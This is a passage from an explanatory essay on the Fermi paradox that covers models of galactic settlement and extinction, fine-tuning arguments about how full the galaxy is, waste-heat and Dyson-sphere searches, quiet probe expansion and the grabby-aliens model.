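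Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, including Wright, tested this with simulations of 10,000 systems in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2020). They included the possibility that good worlds are hard to find, which they called the Aurora effect after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which a planet that looks habitable proves impossible to settle. If stars stood still and ships had a range of ten light years, settlers could reach nearly every suitable system only if at least 38% of all systems were suitable. There is no such threshold when stars move. Settlements move with their stars, and the fastest stars carry the front of settlement at about 100 kilometres per second. The front crosses the galaxy in at most 300 million years, however slow the ships are and however rare suitable worlds are.

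This limit assumes that settlements never die. Where suitable worlds are rare, a settlement might have to survive for hundreds of thousands of years before another suitable world drifted into range.

### A galaxy that never fills up

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues therefore made a second model in which settlements die out and others refound them. Let X be the share of suitable systems that have a living settlement, L the average time a settlement needs between launches and S the average time it lasts. Then

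dX/dt = X(1 − X)/L − X/S

The first term counts new settlements. It includes the factor 1 − X because a ship founds a settlement only if its target is empty. The second term counts deaths. The two balance when

X = 1 − L/S

If settlements launch every 100,000 years and last 200,000, half of the suitable systems are occupied at any time. If they last a million years, 90% are. If they last less than 100,000 years, they die faster than they can replace themselves, and eventually none are left.

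The ecologist Richard Levins used the same equation in 1969 for species that live in scattered patches, and some real populations behave this way. In the Åland Islands of Finland, the Glanville fritillary butterfly usually occupies only a few hundred of about 4,000 suitable meadows. Local populations keep dying out, and butterflies from elsewhere recolonise the empty meadows. A galaxy half-empty for the same reason would give the strong claim some support, because growth would have levelled off with many habitable systems vacant. But settlers would have lived in most of those systems at some point.

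L could be long because starships need so much energy. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite a speculative estimate by Stephen Ashworth for a ship that carries 10,000 people at 5% of the speed of light. The ship would need about six years of the entire energy supply of a civilisation of 900 billion people spread across the solar system.

The solar system might be one of the vacant systems. In one example, 3% of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years. About two thirds of the suitable systems are then occupied, according to the formula, but any one of them has roughly a 10% chance of going a million years without settlers. Earlier visits might have left no trace. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, cite an estimate that artefacts more than about 4 million years old are unlikely to be found on Earth. But the Earth would then have to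 have gone about four million years without settlers, and at 10% for each million years, the chance of that is only one in 10,000. Settlers might also have left machines on the Moon, where they would last much longer.

Settlement fared better in another simulation, surviving in clusters of a few dozen systems where suitable worlds happened to lie close together. The formula predicts that all the settlements would die out, because they lasted 125,000 years on average but needed about 210,000 between launches. Within the clusters, however, neighbours could quickly refound one another's settlements. A system outside the clusters had an 89% chance of going a million years without settlers.

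But that simulation covered only about 6 million years, so it can't show whether a region would stay empty for billions. Its settlements were also identical. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues accept that in reality some would have better ships or last longer, and that these would probably dominate the expansion. One group that lasted twice as long could turn a dying population into a growing one.

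### Does a partly filled galaxy need fine-tuning?

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, doubt that the galaxy is partly full. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) They divide space into "seats", which could be planets or star systems. Technological species appear in empty seats at one rate and disappear from occupied ones at another. If λ is the first rate divided by the second, the share of occupied seats settles at

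F = λ/(1 + λ)

A birth rate 15 times the death rate fills 94% of the seats. Kipping and Lewis rule out a nearly full galaxy because astronomers have found no convincing sign of anyone else, and because the Earth had no technological species for almost all of its history. An optimist must therefore hope that the share of filled seats is too small for the galaxy to be nearly full but large enough for a survey to find somebody.

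However, F lies between 10% and 90% only if λ lies between one ninth and nine, and nobody knows λ even roughly. If λ could be anything from 10⁻²⁰ to 10²⁰, with every power of ten equally likely, the chance that it lies between one ninth and nine is less than 5%. Kipping and Lewis compare the problem to a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which an unknown chemical is dropped into many beakers of water. We would expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none, because dissolving in half would mean that tiny differences between the beakers decided the outcome.

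Their species arise independently in each seat. If systems are instead settled from other occupied systems, as in Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues' model, the coincidence has to be greater. X lies between 10% and 90% only if settlements last between 1.1 and 10 times as long as they take to launch a ship, a ninefold range instead of an 81-fold one.

This argument depends on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, which is made for lack of evidence. Density dependence would also weaken the argument. If crowding shortened the lives of civilisations, so that they died out 1,000 times as fast in a full galaxy as in an empty one, the galaxy would be between 10% and 90% full over about a 700-fold range of birth rates. Still, anyone who explains the empty sky by a partly settled galaxy needs to give some reason why births and deaths would be so nearly equal.

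### Searches for waste heat

Settlers who used a large share of their stars' light would have to give it off as heat, which astronomers can look for in other galaxies. Wright and colleagues argue that settling a whole galaxy would take only about 1% of the galaxy's age. If they are right, nearly all galaxies should be either unsettled or settled throughout. A settled galaxy could glow strongly in the mid-infrared while its visible light dimmed.

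Roger Griffith, Wright and colleagues reported the main results of this search in 2015. They used NASA's WISE satellite to examine about 100,000 galaxies. None turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 gave off enough of this heat to have converted more than half. Dust warmed by young stars naturally gives off the same kind of heat. Michael Garrett then compared the infrared and radio emission of the best candidates and found that most looked like ordinary star-forming galaxies.

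None of the 100,000 galaxies examined showed signs of a civilisation using nearly all of its galaxy's starlight, so such civilisations probably occupy fewer than three galaxies in 100,000. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that life often arises, spreads and keeps increasing its energy use until it is using all the available starlight.

Astronomers have also looked for Dyson spheres around single stars in the Milky Way. Matías Suazo and colleagues (2024) searched data on five million stars and found seven with unexplained infrared heat, all red dwarfs. Tongtian Ren, Garrett and Andrew Siemion soon matched three of the seven to radio sources that are probably distant, dusty galaxies behind the stars. In 2025, sharper radio images showed that one of these sources is a galaxy with an active black hole.

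These searches provide much less evidence about settlement than about energy use. If every star in a galaxy had a civilisation that used as much energy as humanity does now, their waste heat would amount to one part in 19 trillion of the starlight, which no existing survey could detect. Wright and colleagues accept that a waste-heat search might miss sustainable civilisations, and suggest that each search that finds nothing sets an upper limit on how much energy undetected civilisations could be using.

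### Expansion too quiet to see

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (June 2026), Ivliev argues that a civilisation that expands successfully would probably do so with small probes. Once it has machines that can mine, build and repair themselves in space with little supervision, it no longer needs to send people. The probes could carry scientific instruments, archives and perhaps genetic material. Ivliev thinks that such a civilisation would want backup copies of its knowledge and its living things, but would not need an empire or most of a star's light.

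A ten-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 million kilowatt-hours. A square kilometre of solar panels near the Earth's orbit receives that much sunlight in about nine hours. At one launch a year, launching a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years would take 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion probes after a few million years. The actual energy needed would be higher, because a probe also has to slow down at its destination and carry equipment to build others, which may not fit into ten kilograms.

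Astronomers could not detect the waste heat from a megawatt of machinery at every star in the Milky Way, because it would add only about one part in 100 billion billion to the galaxy's light.

Ivliev thinks that old civilisations with the technology for such probes probably never arose within reach of the solar system, because even quiet expansion should have left something here and nobody has found it. But the quieter the expansion, the less we can conclude from finding nothing. Vidal and colleagues argue that the systematic search for probes or traces of past visits has barely begun. If past searches had a 1% chance of noticing a ten-kilogram machine on an asteroid, failing to notice one hardly changes the odds that it is there.

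### Why silence fits several explanations

Radio searches have the same weakness. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, citing a 2018 study by Wright and others, compare the search so far to examining a small pool's worth of seawater, finding no dolphins and concluding that the ocean has none. The firmest observations are that no large settlement is visible in the solar system and that galaxies where a civilisation uses nearly all the starlight are very rare, if they exist at all.

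The sky would look empty whether limits stop every civilisation near home or hardly any civilisations arise. Kipping and Lewis's equation shows why the two are hard to tell apart. It contains only the ratio of civilisations' births to deaths, so a nearly empty galaxy could be one where they almost never begin or one where they begin often and soon end.

Other discoveries could help distinguish between these explanations. If astronomers found signs of industry in the atmospheres of several nearby planets, but no sign that anyone had left them, that would suggest that something limits expansion. Finding simple life on many planets but technology on none would suggest that civilisations are rare for some reason other than a scarcity of life.

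Another explanation for the empty sky requires no limit on expansion. As Berezin argued, a species can find itself alone only in a place that expansion has not yet reached. This point is central to Hanson and colleagues' model of "grabby aliens", which are civilisations that expand and visibly change whatever they occupy.

Hanson and colleagues start from the fact that humans appeared early in the universe's history. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but some small stars will shine for trillions of years. If intelligent life has to pass through six very unlikely steps, the chance that it has appeared on a planet by time t grows roughly as t⁶. Only one in 64 of the species that arise on such a planet would do so in the first half of its habitable life. Most should therefore arise around long-lived stars in the distant future, unless something prevents it. They propose that expanding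 civilisations will prevent it by occupying the empty planets first. Our early appearance is less puzzling if intelligent life doesn't need six such steps, or if planets around small stars are poorly suited to life.

This selection effect weakens Hart's argument, because any species able to look for settlers on Earth would be certain to find none. But the effect does not make a crowded galaxy likely. Settlers can cross the Milky Way in a few million years, so if several civilisations had set out over the past few billion years, humans would have had to evolve in a place that all of them missed. Grabby civilisations have to be rare enough that most galaxies never produce one.

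Settlement between galaxies requires less precise timing, though the window is still narrow. In the simplest version of Kipping's formula, in which the number of relevant launches grows as the fourth power of time, a half-full universe becomes 99.9% full by the time it is 1.8 times as old. Centauri Dreams reports his conclusion that, to fit what we see, launches must be as rare as about one per 100 billion billion stars in a billion years. He says this looks like another case of fine-tuning, but adds that the answer depends on how we reason from our own existence, which philosophers have not settled.

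Hanson and colleagues also have to explain why the sky looks untouched if such civilisations already hold almost half of the universe. They argue that the fronts move at a large fraction of the speed of light. If the fronts were slow, we would by now see huge altered regions, but light from a fast front arrives only shortly before the settlers do. If settlers left a galaxy 100 million light years away and travelled here at half the speed of light, astronomers would have 100 million years to notice them. If the settlers travelled at 90% of the speed of light, astronomers would have 11 million years.
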